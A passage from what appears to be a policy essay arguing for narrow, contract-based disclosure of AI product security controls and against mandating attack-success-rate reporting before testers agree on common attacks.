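The main argument against waiting is that a consensus process can go on indefinitely. Friedman and Leiserson themselves say that building consensus is always hard without a deadline, and that delay "could be lethal" given how fast AI is advancing. Voluntary disclosure has had time to work, at least among the largest developers, but the California Legislature still concluded that it needed to make reporting mandatory and standardised.

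Requiring security fields can also speed up agreement on what their terms mean. Suppliers have little reason to agree on what "input filter" means while they can leave the field blank. If customers started rejecting vague answers, suppliers would want a shared definition so they could give every customer the same answer.

The danger is that a government requires the wrong thing, as the June 2026 proposal to require AIBOMs in US defence contracts could do. Unless the rules defined security controls precisely, the compulsory field would be no more informative than the voluntary one, and officials might wrongly conclude that they had dealt with the issue.

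A narrower requirement would avoid most of this. Large buyers could start now by using a contract clause like the bank's to ask commercial suppliers where each control runs and whether it comes with the product. They could ask only for the date and conditions of the last test, not the result, and accept "not tested" as an answer. Suppliers already know these things or can say that they don't, so the missing vocabulary and the shortage of auditors aren't good reasons to wait. Friedman and Leiserson's concern about fragmentation still applies, so it would help if buyers in the same industry used the same wording.

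Reporting an attack success rate should stay optional until testers agree on a common set of attacks and on how often to replace it. Marlow reported that 30 of 500 attempts succeeded, but a competitor could choose weaker attacks and report only five. Requiring the figure now would favor the supplier with the weakest test.
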